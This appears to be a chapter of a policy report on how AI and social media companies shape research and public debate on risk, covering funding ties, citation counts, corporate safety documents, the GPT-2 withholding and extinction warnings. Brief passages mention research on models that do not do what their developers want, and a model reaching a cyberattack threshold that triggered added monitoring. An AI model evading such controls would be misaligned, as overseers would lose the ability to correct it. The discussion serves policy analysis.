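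Abdalla and Abdalla then expanded their definition of a tie to include PhD funding and past jobs, including internships. Under that definition, 32 of the 33 ethics researchers with a known history had one. An internship ten years ago is weak evidence of influence today, and they claim only that repeated friendly contact with a company's outlook may lead researchers to absorb some of it.

The title alludes to Project Whitecoat, a tobacco industry campaign to recruit sympathetic scientists. Abdalla and Abdalla say they chose the comparison partly for the gut reaction it provokes. Lawsuits revealed the tobacco companies' intentions, but no comparable files exist for technology companies, so they don't claim that these companies set out to distort research. They also accept that most people think technology companies have done more good than harm.

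By 1986 the tobacco industry's research council had spent more than $130 million and supported nearly 2,600 papers, but most of the money went to work unrelated to the health effects of smoking. Whatever the industry's motive, this research didn't tell the public what they needed to know about smoking, though much of it was good.

A newer and much larger count, *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, Ruas and colleagues, 2025), used funding statements from 49,811 papers at ten leading AI conferences between 1998 and 2022. The share with company funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. From 2018 to 2022, public bodies and non-profits funded about half of all papers and companies about a tenth.

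Industry's share for 2020 was 38% in the count of papers with at least one author who worked for a company, and 11% in the count of papers whose authors acknowledged company funding. Gnewuch and colleagues call their 11% figure a lower bound, since authors can leave funders out. Their database also lacked NeurIPS, one of the field's most important conferences.

### Why company papers get more citations

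AI company papers attract far more citations than their number would suggest. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compares 9,439 papers on generative AI, dated January 2020 to March 2025, from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. It credits each institution with its share of a paper's authors, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counts as half an OpenAI paper. Counted this way, the companies produced 1,527 papers with an average of 78 citations, and the universities 3,578 with an average of 22.

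Average citations per paper differed widely between companies. OpenAI's papers averaged 278 citations, while Microsoft's averaged 32, barely more than the University of Washington's 30. The companies' overall average would rise to about 87 if the data included the 13,000 citations to a single OpenAI paper.

*Who is leading in AI?* (2023) cites a finding that AI papers involving companies get about twice as many citations as other AI papers. Gnewuch and colleagues found that 12% of company-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funders and 2% of papers with no funder.

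Company papers may be cited more because they are better, since companies hire strong researchers and can run experiments that nobody else can afford. Researchers who use a company's model also tend to cite the paper that introduced it, whatever they think of the company's views on risk, and critics cite the papers they attack. A famous name may also attract readers. Separating these explanations would require grading the papers without knowing who wrote them, which none of these studies did.

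Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for safety and reliability research than any of the six universities, so a newcomer to AI safety is likely to come across the companies' work early.

### What the safety research covers

Strauss and colleagues used an OpenAI model to help classify 1,178 of the papers as safety and reliability research. The companies' most influential work in this group was on alignment (getting a model to behave as its developer intends) and on testing models, mostly before release.

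To find research on risks that appear once people are using a model, Strauss and colleagues searched the titles and abstracts of all the papers for words related to subjects such as misinformation, persuasion, medicine, finance and copyright. Only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers matched, so both groups neglected these risks. The difference between them was larger on some subjects, such as misinformation, where universities had 53 papers and companies had 8, although universities published only 2.3 times as many papers overall. On accuracy, which includes invented facts and coding errors, companies had 24 papers and universities had 28.

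A keyword search can miss relevant papers. The medical one looked for words such as "hospital" and "clinician", so it could have missed a paper on chatbots that advise patients at home. The collection also excluded system cards, where companies report many of their risk tests, and it couldn't include what companies learn from their users and keep private. Strauss and colleagues suspect that this private knowledge is extensive, because companies record how people use their products and have good legal reasons not to publicize the harm they find.

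In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) sorted a narrower set of 80 papers on building safer models that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Thirty-one were about making better use of human feedback in training, and nineteen were about interpretability, the attempt to work out what is happening inside a model. None were about the dangers of AI systems interacting with each other, or about limiting the damage from a model that isn't inclined to do what its developer wants.

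Commercial incentives explain part of this pattern. Training on human feedback makes a chatbot more helpful as well as less offensive, so a company would want to do it anyway. Delaney and colleagues expected three subjects to stay neglected without outside funding: interactions between AI systems, models that are safe by design, and small, deliberate demonstrations of AI misbehaviour that researchers can use to test remedies. But the companies may have done safety work that they didn't publish, for example because it would help a competitor or an attacker. The count also stops in mid-2024, so the zeros may be out of date.

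Any such count depends on how the counter defines safety. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) compares the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which addressed harms from the ordinary use of AI, such as discrimination, with SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that mainly addressed mass casualties and enormous financial damage. A model could meet the standards in one document without meeting those in the other.

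*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) describes the community that promoted the second meaning. The community formed from the early 2000s around effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and around concern for the distant future and human extinction. Its members keep in touch and recruit through web forums and career advice, and they produce forecasts, research papers and prize competitions. Philanthropists have paid for much of this, including Sam Bankman-Fried until his cryptocurrency exchange went bankrupt in 2022. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that the community may have lost some of academia's strengths by building its own institutions outside universities.

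Members of this community work in companies, universities and policy organisations, so an expert outside the companies isn't always an independent check on those inside. Goldman's caution about disciples and gurus applies when a company researcher, an academic and a government adviser agree about AI risk after learning about it from the same forums.

The community's history also counts against the theory that AI companies invented the fear of AI to sell their products. The community is older than OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, and Delaney and colleagues note that a wish to reduce large-scale risks was an important motive for founding all three.

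### Industry ties in social media research

Social media research has a similar problem to AI research, because the companies hold the data, employ many of the scientists and fund some of the others. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) traced these ties in 295 papers from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and four related journals.

The researchers looked for three kinds of tie between each of the 1,210 authors and Meta, X, Google or Microsoft: a job, funding, or a paper written with a company employee. They searched a public database of publications and the companies' announcements of grants and fellowships, then checked every job and grant by hand against another source. A paper counted as "disclosable" if an author's tie fell within the journal's period for declaring interests: three years at *Nature*, four at *PNAS* and five at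 *Science*.

| Group | Share |
|---|---|
| Papers with a company employee among the authors | 8% |
| Papers that declare a competing interest | 13% |
| Papers in which a reader could find any tie to industry | 20% |
| Papers whose authors had a disclosable tie in public records | 49% |
| Papers whose academic editor had a disclosable tie | 35% |
| Named peer reviewers with a disclosable tie | 30% |

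In 227 of the papers, the authors stated that they had no competing interests. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found ties for 42% of these.

The 49% figure is too broad to measure influence. Past collaboration was the most common tie, and a Microsoft grant counts even if the paper is about Twitter. A paper with more authors is also more likely to include one with a tie. Only 21% of authors had one, but if ties were distributed at random, a four-author paper would have a 61% chance of including at least one author with a tie. But 49% is probably too low as a count of ties. When Bak-Coleman and colleagues checked editors' CVs, they found that public records had revealed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor.

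The top tenth of authors accounted for 79% of company support, measured in years of funding or collaboration, and almost everyone with six or more papers in the collection had a company tie. Companies may have sought out scientists who were already successful, or scientists may have become successful because they had access to company data.

Editors decide which papers a journal accepts, and none of the editors' industry ties appeared in the published papers. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that 11% of the papers handled by editors with industry ties were by the editor's own current or recent co-authors. They found no such case among the other editors.

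They also estimate that about 80% of the papers had at least one author, editor or reviewer with a tie, which they call "industrial saturation". Of the 295 papers, 194 (66%) had a known tie through an author or editor. The rest of the estimate is inferred, because most reviewers are anonymous. Only 82 reviewers, on 49 papers, had let the journal publish their names, and 30% of those reviewers had ties.

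In a simplified version of the calculation, each of the other 101 papers has two reviewers, and each reviewer has a 30% chance of a tie. About 51% of those papers, or 52, would then have at least one reviewer with a tie, bringing the total to 83%. Bak-Coleman and colleagues' model gives 79.9%, with a plausible range from 74% to 85%. If anonymous reviewers had ties half as often as the named ones, the simplified total would fall to 75%.

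They conclude that at most one paper in five is likely to be independent of industry influence. This conclusion goes further than the data, which record only ties to industry. A reviewer who wrote a paper with a Google employee four years ago may have had no wish or opportunity to help Google.

Papers with ties got about twice as much attention as the others in citations, news stories, policy documents and Wikipedia articles. As with AI papers, the difference may reflect better data, better scientists or better publicity. Bak-Coleman and colleagues don't claim to know which.

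They also sorted the papers into five topics based on the sources each paper cited. Ties were unusually common in research on why people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on platform dynamics. In research on mental health, political behaviour and social networks, ties were about as common as in the whole collection. The misinformation papers got about half as many citations each as the platform papers, but there were nearly twice as many of them.

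Companies may prefer research that looks for the problem in users' behaviour rather than in the product. Researchers' need for company data doesn't obviously explain the tilt toward studying users, since they would seem to need that data most when studying how a platform works. Companies could have produced the tilt by changing what scientists study or by supporting scientists who already studied users, and the count can't distinguish between these explanations. Bak-Coleman and colleagues also didn't test whether papers with ties to companies reached different conclusions from other papers on the same topic.

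Some of the researchers list ties of their own, including West's role in a $50,000 Meta grant in 2018. The researchers haven't released their data because it would identify individuals, so others would have to repeat the search to check it.

### Whether disclosure would help

Cailin O'Connor, one of West's co-authors, has since taken up the issue in philosophy, where technology companies now pay for fellowships, research centres and consulting on AI ethics. In *Time for Philosophy's COI Policies to Grow Up*, O'Connor and Callender (2026) call on philosophy journals to require authors to disclose such ties. About 170 people had signed their open letter when they published the essay.

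The philosopher Victor Kumar replied that disclosure is fine but that the worry is misplaced. Kumar argued that most work in AI ethics is hostile to AI, and that the professional and social rewards for criticising the industry distort the field more than the industry's money does. Callender answered that a small amount of sponsored work can still have a large effect outside the field. Public and non-profit funders paid for most of the research linking smoking to lung cancer, yet the tobacco industry delayed action for decades.

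Both points apply to AI risk. A count of industry money leaves out other pressures on researchers, including those that favour alarm or criticism. But legislators hear from a few witnesses rather than weighing the whole literature, and a company can help decide which scientists become prominent enough to testify.

### How a company can mislead without a false result

Bak-Coleman and colleagues (2025) describe ways a company can shape the evidence without fraud. It can publish welcome findings and keep unwelcome ones private, or fund outside scientists whose work already suits it, as in Holman and Bruner's simulation. It can also pay for good research on other causes of the same harm, as Coca-Cola did when it funded work on lack of exercise as a cause of obesity.

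Companies can also favour a conclusion through the design of a study. Twitter's researchers tested whether notes written by users slowed the spread of misleading posts, and found that people shared a post less after a note appeared. But most sharing happens soon after someone posts, before any note appears. Later research that accounted for the delay found no detectable effect on total sharing.

Experiments that ask people to give up a platform for a few weeks may miss harm that builds up over years, or that reaches people through friends who still use the platform.

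The drop in Trump votes among people who left Facebook shows how much can depend on the statistical threshold. Researchers often judge a result by its p-value, the chance of seeing a difference at least that large if there were no real effect. The usual threshold is 0.05, but Meta's researchers used 0.10 in their study of Facebook's benefits for well-being. The table applies both thresholds to the drop in votes, before and after the correction for the number of outcomes.

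| Value for the drop in Trump votes | Threshold | Does it count as an effect? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.015, before correction | 0.05 | Yes |
| 0.076, after correction | 0.05 | No (the published verdict) |
| 0.015, before correction | 0.10 | Yes |
| 0.076, after correction | 0.10 | Yes |

Every row uses the same data. By the standard Meta's researchers used for benefits, the drop in votes would have counted as an effect even after the correction. Different teams ran the two studies and may have followed different habits, so the contrast doesn't prove that anyone picked a threshold to suit the company. AI companies make a similar choice when they decide how much better a new model must do on a dangerous task before they treat the difference as a warning.

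## How AI companies write about risk and about themselves

AI companies explain their decisions about risk in blog posts, safety frameworks and advice to governments. These texts are public, so anyone can see which dangers a company named and who it thought was competent to judge them.

### Seventy-five documents from three companies

De, Lima and Zou (2026), in *What is Safety?*, studied how OpenAI, Google and Anthropic write about safety. They chose these companies for their chatbots' market share and searched each company's website for seven words: harm, responsibility, trust, safety, transparency, accountability and mitigation. They collected the top 25 results for each company, 75 documents in all, finishing in July 2025. Thirty-eight were updates on policies and safety measures, 28 were opinion pieces, and nine were help pages or research. Two of the researchers read samples separately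 and compared notes to draw up a list of codes, such as "developer responsibility" and "metaphors". One of them then coded the whole collection.

The companies based their claim to expertise partly on the fact that they build the technology. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI wrote that it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to address advanced AI's effects on society, since advocacy alone wouldn't be enough. OpenAI was explaining its own strategy, but the sentence is also boundary-work, because it makes building powerful models a condition of having much influence over their risks. Few universities or governments could meet that condition. The companies also drew on the authority of people from other fields. When OpenAI set up a safety committee, it announced that a retired US Army general and former security officials would advise the committee. The members included Sam Altman,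 the chief executive whose decisions the committee would review.

De and colleagues distinguish responsibility, the duty to prevent harm, from accountability, the duty to answer for harm that has happened. The companies spread responsibility widely. Google put developers at the "frontline of defense", asked governments and civil society for guidance, and warned users not to trust AI too much. The documents were much vaguer about who would face consequences for harm. On legal liability, Google advised governments to be cautious and to change the general rules only after thorough research had shown that existing law was failing. Like Robert Kehoe's rule for leaded petrol, this approach requires people to be harmed before the rules change. Google's worry that bad liability rules could blame the wrong people is reasonable, but accepting liability would also show confidence in the product, as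 guarantees do in Grossman's car example.

The companies did ask for some regulation, including rules that would make them publish their risk policies and test results. Anthropic urged governments to act promptly but wanted the rules to be "as surgical as possible", arguing that needlessly burdensome rules would discredit the ones that prevent catastrophes. That could well happen, but whether a rule is surgical depends on what it is meant to prevent. If the aim is to prevent catastrophes, a rule against discrimination by AI looks like an unrelated burden.

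Anthropic compared testing AI models to monitoring radiation at nuclear power stations and test-flying new aircraft. De and colleagues argue that such comparisons strengthen AI companies' authority by making AI seem both momentous and manageable. The comparisons could also weaken that authority by supporting the case for licensing AI, since a nuclear power station needs a government licence and an airliner needs a government certificate.

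One of Google's comparisons, the 1975 Asilomar conference, was more favorable to self-regulation. There, biologists drew up safety guidelines for their own experiments with recombinant DNA. Shevlane's Oxford doctoral thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, cites the scholar Benjamin Hurlbut's criticism of that model. Hurlbut argues that the biologists treated the danger as a laboratory problem, which left ecologists and the public with no part in solving it.

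The study covers only three firms, which can't represent the industry, and it chose documents by search ranking, which doesn't give a systematic sample of what a company has written. The search terms included "responsibility" and "accountability", so the documents were bound to discuss both. The best evidence of boundary-work would be a company describing itself differently to different audiences, but De and colleagues couldn't check for this because they weren't sure whom each document was for. Their coding is interpretive, as they acknowledge, and other readers might code the same passages differently. They didn't test whether the documents persuade anyone, but they suggest doing so with surveys or experiments.

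### Who gets to judge the danger

The disagreement over interpretation is clearest in Google's white paper advising governments on AI governance. Google wrote that self-regulation, or regulation shared with government, works best for the vast majority of AI problems. It made an exception for uses that could transform society, where it said letting companies set the standards would be "undemocratic". De and colleagues read the exception as a way for Google to strengthen its authority over everything else. But they would presumably also have objected if Google had claimed authority over the exceptional cases, so on this reading nothing Google wrote could count in its favour.

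A simpler reading is that Google distinguished between knowing about a danger and having the right to decide what to do about it. It conceded that expertise doesn't give a company that right on the largest questions. The white paper still favors companies, because someone has to decide which uses are exceptional, and a developer will often be the first to know about such a use.

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, covers a narrower set of dangers. Anthropic (2026) describes it as the "voluntary framework" it uses against catastrophic risks, so everyday fraud or biased hiring falls outside it. The policy requires Anthropic to report on the risks it covers and sets rules for outside reviews. Since April 2026, Anthropic's choice of reviewers has needed approval from its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body the company set up to help it keep to its public mission. The trust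 can also request a review. Anthropic has therefore given up some control over who checks its work, but only to a body it created, not to critics or regulators.

The risks a company chooses to cover in its own policy may influence which risks legislators write into law. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, company frameworks served as a foundation for SB 53 in California, the RAISE Act in New York and the EU's AI Act.

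OpenAI's announcements about its model Astra are an example of a company judging a model by rules it wrote itself. In August 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was revising its safety framework after Astra came close to the framework's "critical" threshold for cyberattacks. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached that threshold. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

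The verdict was inconvenient for OpenAI because it required stronger safeguards. Constantin reported that the new monitoring added about 20% computing overhead. That overhead makes the warning more credible, but OpenAI also told customers in the announcement that it had built an exceptionally capable model, so it may have gained some good advertising in return.

OpenAI names a wider range of risks when it addresses policymakers. Its June policy agenda (OpenAI, 2026) has headings for frontier models, young people's safety, jobs, deepfakes and energy, among others, though discrimination and copyright have no heading of their own. The agenda also covers issues for teachers, parents and labour economists, whereas someone who read only the announcement about Astra might think that AI risk was mainly a matter for security engineers.

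### GPT-2, the model OpenAI held back

OpenAI claimed the right to judge whether a model was too dangerous to release well before it had a safety framework. AI researchers usually published their models so that others could check and build on them. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, which could write a page or more of fairly coherent text, but released only a smaller version, 8% of the full model's size according to MIT Technology Review.

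OpenAI warned in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that people could use the full GPT-2 model to write misleading news, impersonate others, or mass-produce abuse and spam. It called its decision to withhold that model an experiment and admitted it wasn't sure the decision was right. It also suggested that governments monitor AI's abilities and effects more systematically. In May it adopted a "staged release", publishing larger versions one at a time while it watched for misuse.

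Shevlane interviewed AI researchers, including OpenAI staff, between 2019 and 2021 and gave them pseudonyms. A senior OpenAI employee recalled colleagues trying out the model and growing alarmed by what it wrote, including fake news about Brexit. Some people urged the company not to release it before the US elections of November 2018. The employee also described a "symbolic" motive of changing publishing habits before more dangerous models arrived. OpenAI noticed that Google was about to discuss similar technology, and the employee remembered thinking, "We should try and frame this."

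The interview suggests that OpenAI wanted both to prevent misuse and to lead the discussion of it. This is one insider's recollection, but it is more believable because admitting a wish to frame the debate doesn't flatter the company.

Many researchers accused OpenAI of hype. It had briefed journalists before most scientists could see the work, and one researcher mocked the idea that a slightly better score on a standard test had suddenly made a model dangerous. Shevlane explains that the accusation was hard to avoid because a powerful new ability often both earns a scientist credit and makes a model risky. A laboratory can therefore hardly warn about its own model without seeming to boast, so a boastful tone is poor evidence that a warning is insincere.

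OpenAI also controlled who could study the danger. It offered partnerships to outside researchers but had to approve each project, and in its six-month report it named only four groups, which studied how easily false text fools people, how extremists might use the model, how biased it was, and how to detect its writing. One member of OpenAI's policy team told Shevlane that AI researchers could help with detection but had no idea how someone might use the model to topple a government in East Africa. OpenAI therefore consulted disinformation experts, which was a sensible way to widen the range of expertise, although OpenAI still chose the experts.

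Academic AI researchers also did boundary-work. Many thought that a model's danger was a technical question for people like them, and that the answer to risky research was more research. OpenAI had restricted access to GPT-2 to slow the spread of such models, but the restrictions helped to spread them by prompting researchers to build their own. A team at the University of Washington, frustrated by the limited access, built a similar model called Grover and showed that it could detect machine-written fake news. Graduate students at Brown University, who hadn't obtained access either, made their own copy of GPT-2 and released it.

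Salesforce took a different approach when it released a comparable model, CTRL. It said that experts at the Partnership on AI, a non-profit with many member organisations, had reviewed the decision and drawn on values from across society. Shevlane found that only the Partnership's own staff had taken part, and that they had given Salesforce a list of questions to consider without recommending whether to release the model. Salesforce told Shevlane that its answers were confidential. A company can evidently use outsiders' authority to justify releasing a model as well as withholding one.

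OpenAI released the full GPT-2 in November 2019, reporting "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Partners at Cornell University had found that people rated the full model's writing 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, barely above the 6.72 for a version about half the size. Another partner had shown that extremists could adapt the model to produce propaganda.

The lack of visible misuse counts somewhat against the original fears, since the half-size version was nearly as convincing and had been public since August. But OpenAI acknowledged that it couldn't see every threat, and it had no way to know what would have happened if it had released everything in February. According to Shevlane's senior source, a colleague warned in April 2019 that OpenAI, which was already making decisions about release, was nowhere near having enough research to make them well.

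### Whose interests the warnings serve

The dispute over GPT-2 was about fake news and spam. Since 2023, leaders of AI companies have also warned that AI could cause human extinction, and critics have questioned their motives more sharply.

Writing for AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies automated decision-making, Kayser-Bril (2026) makes the critics' case in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*. Kayser-Bril argues that AI executives point to enormous future dangers, which makes present harms look small and suggests that only the people who built the systems can control them. Tobacco companies, by contrast, responded to unwelcome evidence by asking for more research. In March 2023, Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models, but none of them observed one. In September 2023, Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European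 Commission, repeated an extinction warning signed by the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. Seconds later she praised the industry's voluntary rules in the United States, and within months, according to Kayser-Bril, she was pushing to weaken the EU's AI Act.

Kayser-Bril doubts that executives planned this together and thinks they more likely saw that the story worked. The sequence of events suggests, but doesn't show, that the warning changed European policy. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers a simpler explanation for why investment and alarm rose together: ChatGPT attracted investment, and the faster development that followed made people more worried.

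In California, talk of catastrophe led to a bill, SB 1047, that would have required safety tests and made companies legally liable. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), who are critical of the extinction debate, report that the bill was drafted with help from the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the warning that von der Leyen repeated. Much of the industry, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, opposed the bill, and the governor vetoed it in 2024. Critics object that such bills draw attention away from existing harms, which is a different complaint from saying that extinction talk protects companies from regulation.

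Defenders of the warnings also point out that the AI safety community and some of the warnings predate the companies. In February 2015, Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. He had no AI company to promote at the time, although he co-founded OpenAI months later. However, an early warning can't show why a company keeps repeating it.

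Scientists without a company to protect have given similar warnings. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the most cited researchers in AI, signed the 2023 statement. The arguments in academic journals offer weaker support. Bareis and colleagues reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk and found many bold claims with little evidence. Some papers assumed that a dangerous AI would be conscious, but an AI could be dangerous without being conscious. The review covered only articles in two academic databases, and Bareis and colleagues acknowledge that much of the debate happens elsewhere. Better papers might also support the same claims.

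The companies also disagree with each other about the risk. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, said in 2016 that fear of an AI takeover was "more hysterical" than valid. In 2023 Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes the chips that most AI companies use, said he had never worried about the technology. If warning of extinction were good for the whole industry, more of its leaders would presumably do it.

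This is a strong argument against an industry-wide conspiracy but a weaker one against the idea that each company says what suits it. A young laboratory that needs investors and ambitious engineers may gain from making AI sound momentous, while a company with a large existing business may prefer calm. Altman's tone became more cheerful as OpenAI grew. In 2023 he said he didn't think everyone would go extinct, and an essay he published in September 2024 didn't mention extinction. He may have changed his mind as he learned more, or his interests may have changed.

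The last reply is that a company trying to avoid regulation would be unlikely to draw attention to the dangers of its product. The record is mixed, because the companies have asked for regulation in general but opposed some specific rules. A better test is whether a company accepts the costs of acting on its own warnings. According to GovAI, the first version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. That promise was potentially expensive, but Anthropic could rewrite the policy, and it released a substantially changed version in February 2026.

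A sincere warning can benefit the person who gives it. Holman and Bruner's simulation of drug research shows how funders can shape a field by choosing among honest researchers, and investors could have a similar effect on AI. Suppose some engineers think AI is harmless, some think it is too dangerous to build, and others think it is dangerous but safest in their own hands. The last group has a reason to start a company, and their view of AI's power may appeal to investors. The industry could then be full of leaders who sincerely hold a view that is also good for business. Neither their sincerity nor their profit would show whether that view is correct.

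AI companies' warnings often claim both that AI is dangerous and that the company giving the warning is the right one to build it. Bengio and Hinton's agreement that AI is dangerous supports only the first claim.

### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Critics also argue that the warnings do harm whatever their motive, because they draw attention away from problems AI is already causing. In 2023 an editorial in the journal *Nature* urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI poses risks now. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a reply by a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, asks why people shouldn't care about both. Experiments can partly test whether people are able to.

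Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five news headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they differed in content but not in tone.

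Everyone then rated AI's risks and benefits. If the critics are right, people who read about extinction should have rated present harms, such as bias, misinformation and job losses, as less serious. The table shows how reading about extinction changed those ratings. The p-values are corrected for the number of hypotheses, and the usual threshold for statistical significance is 0.05.

| Rating of present harms | Experiment | Change | Corrected p-value |
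|---|---|---|---|
| Whether AI can cause them (scale of 1 to 5) | First | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Whether AI can cause them (1 to 5) | Third | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Whether AI can cause them (1 to 10) | Third | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| How likely they are within ten years (1 to 10) | Second | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| How likely they are within ten years (1 to 10) | Third | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| How large their impact would be (1 to 10) | Second | −0.42 | 0.051 |
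| How large their impact would be (1 to 10) | Third | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven changes are increases, though only one is statistically clear. The other is a drop of 0.42 points in the second experiment, which just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after correction. Hoes and Gilardi repeated the question in the third experiment with a larger sample and found no drop. Their reported figures imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4 for the repeat, so a drop as large as the earlier one looks unlikely.

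The extinction headlines raised people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on the five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. Participants in the third experiment still thought AI was more able and more likely to cause present harms than existential ones.

The experiments are good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make ordinary people stop caring about bias or job losses. But they tested only five headlines, and months of such coverage might have a different effect. Hoes and Gilardi also didn't vary who gave the warning, so the results don't show whether a company gains trust by warning of extinction.

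The critics' argument is more serious when applied to institutions than to individuals. A person can worry about both extinction and discrimination, but a legislative committee that spends its day on extinction has less time to discuss discrimination. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments do not show what happens to funding and regulators' attention. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* rejects much of the distraction argument but accepts that executives could draw attention away from present harms by resisting regulation and promoting self-regulation. To find out whether they have done so, researchers would need to compare how legislatures and funders divided their time and money before and after the warnings became prominent.

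## Who treats the companies as experts

An AI company has epistemic authority on risk only with people who accept its judgement. Journalists often quote technology companies, but most Americans say they don't trust these companies. Legislators often consult the companies and sometimes overrule them.

### Whom journalists quote

Barakat (2024), in *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, analysed a sample of *New York Times* articles on AI from January to March 2024. Of the people quoted, 67% worked in the commercial technology industry. *Selective Perspectives*, Barakat's longer account of the study, reports that only 6% came from civil society organisations, such as campaign groups and charities. The 67% is a share of people, not quotations, and covers the whole technology industry, not just frontier AI companies.

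Barakat also looked at what reporters called their sources. Reporters usually called people from the industry "experts" or "AI experts", but in one article a Berkeley professor was an "outside expert". Reporters who write this way are doing boundary-work for the companies, probably without meaning to.

Tanner and Bryden (2023) did an earlier count of 1,000 articles. According to *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026), their main finding was that journalists quoted corporate sources far more than any others and that no civil society voice was among the 25 most quoted. A top-25 list exaggerates the gap somewhat, because Sam Altman can appear in hundreds of articles, while fifty small charities that appear in a few each would never make the list.

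Critics of the industry have funders too. The European AI & Society Fund supported the media research by Tanner and Bryden's organisation, Rootcause, and it also supports Birhane's laboratory. The fund says in *Shaping the AI debate* that it wants to help civil society change how people talk about AI.

*Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence* (Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker, 2025) found a much smaller lead for industry. Coders read 1,588 articles from eight newspapers in Switzerland, Germany, Britain and the United States, and recorded who put forward each interpretation of AI. Journalists supplied 63% of the interpretations. The table leaves journalists out and adds an older British count from the Reuters Institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* (2019).

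| Coverage | Unit | Industry | Academics or scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| British news, 2018 | Individual sources | 33% | 17% |
| Eight newspapers, 2020–2022, coded by hand | Interpretations of AI | 36% | 31% |
| The same newspapers, coded by software | Appearances by named people and groups | 22% | 24% |
| *New York Times*, early 2024 | People quoted | 67% | at most 27% |

The second and third rows describe the same newspapers. The software put politicians first, with 38%, because it counted anyone who was the subject of a sentence, whether or not they offered a view. The *Times* figure may be so much higher because of the newspaper, the method or the date. The articles Zai and colleagues studied end two weeks before the release of ChatGPT, which turned AI into a major business story.

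Some of the academics whom journalists quote also work for companies. The Reuters Institute counted how often major news outlets had mentioned the 150 most cited academic AI specialists in Britain and the 150 most cited in the United States, up to September 2019. The 16% with industry ties received 65% of the mentions but only 18% of the academic citations. On average, each was in the news about nine times as often as a colleague without such ties. Twelve of the 300 scholars had 64% of all mentions, so a few famous people account for much of this. Company press offices may have made them famous, or companies may have hired people who were famous already.

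A quotation also doesn't show that the journalist believed it. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a study of three newspapers in the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil, which found that coverage up to September 2023 was more critical than the usual complaint about hype suggests. But João Magalhães, one of the researchers, thinks journalists served the companies' interests by treating AI as inevitable.

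None of these counts separates statements about risk from everything else. This is a serious gap, because a reporter who quotes Altman on a lawsuit is treating him as a party to it, not as an authority on AI risk. Warning about risk also doesn't seem to guarantee attention. Carma's *OpenAI owns the AI conversation* reports that in 12,000 articles from 2025, OpenAI received 22% of the coverage of AI companies and Anthropic, which stresses safety more, received 4%. OpenAI had far more users, which probably explains most of the difference.

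### What the public thinks

Americans have little trust in the companies. Anthropic (2026) commissioned the polling firm YouGov to survey 51,993 Americans in November and December 2025. Only 15% said they trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution in the survey. The federal government got 20% and independent experts got 43%. The result is fairly credible because Anthropic had no obvious reason to want its own industry to score poorly. However, it did use the finding by presenting its own policy proposals as a response.

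Other surveys have found similar results. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 27% of Americans had at least some trust in businesses in general to use AI responsibly, down from 31% a year earlier. Among adults under 30, the share fell from 30% to 20%.

Many Americans distrust both the companies and the government on AI. In February 2026, 59% of American adults had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it effectively, according to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026). Much of the distrust of government depends on who is in power. Between 2024 and 2026, as the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican, the share with little or no confidence in government regulation rose from 54% to 74% among Democrats and fell from 70% to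 61% among Republicans.

These questions are about conduct and decisions, so they measure epistemic authority imperfectly. Someone could think that Anthropic shouldn't decide the future of AI and still believe the company when it announces that a model can break into computer systems. A question in AP-NORC's *State of the facts 2026* (2026) comes closer to measuring epistemic authority, though it isn't specific to AI. In that survey, 49% of adults said they would be extremely or very likely to believe a piece of information if scientists had verified it, compared with 19% for federal agencies and 13% for a business.

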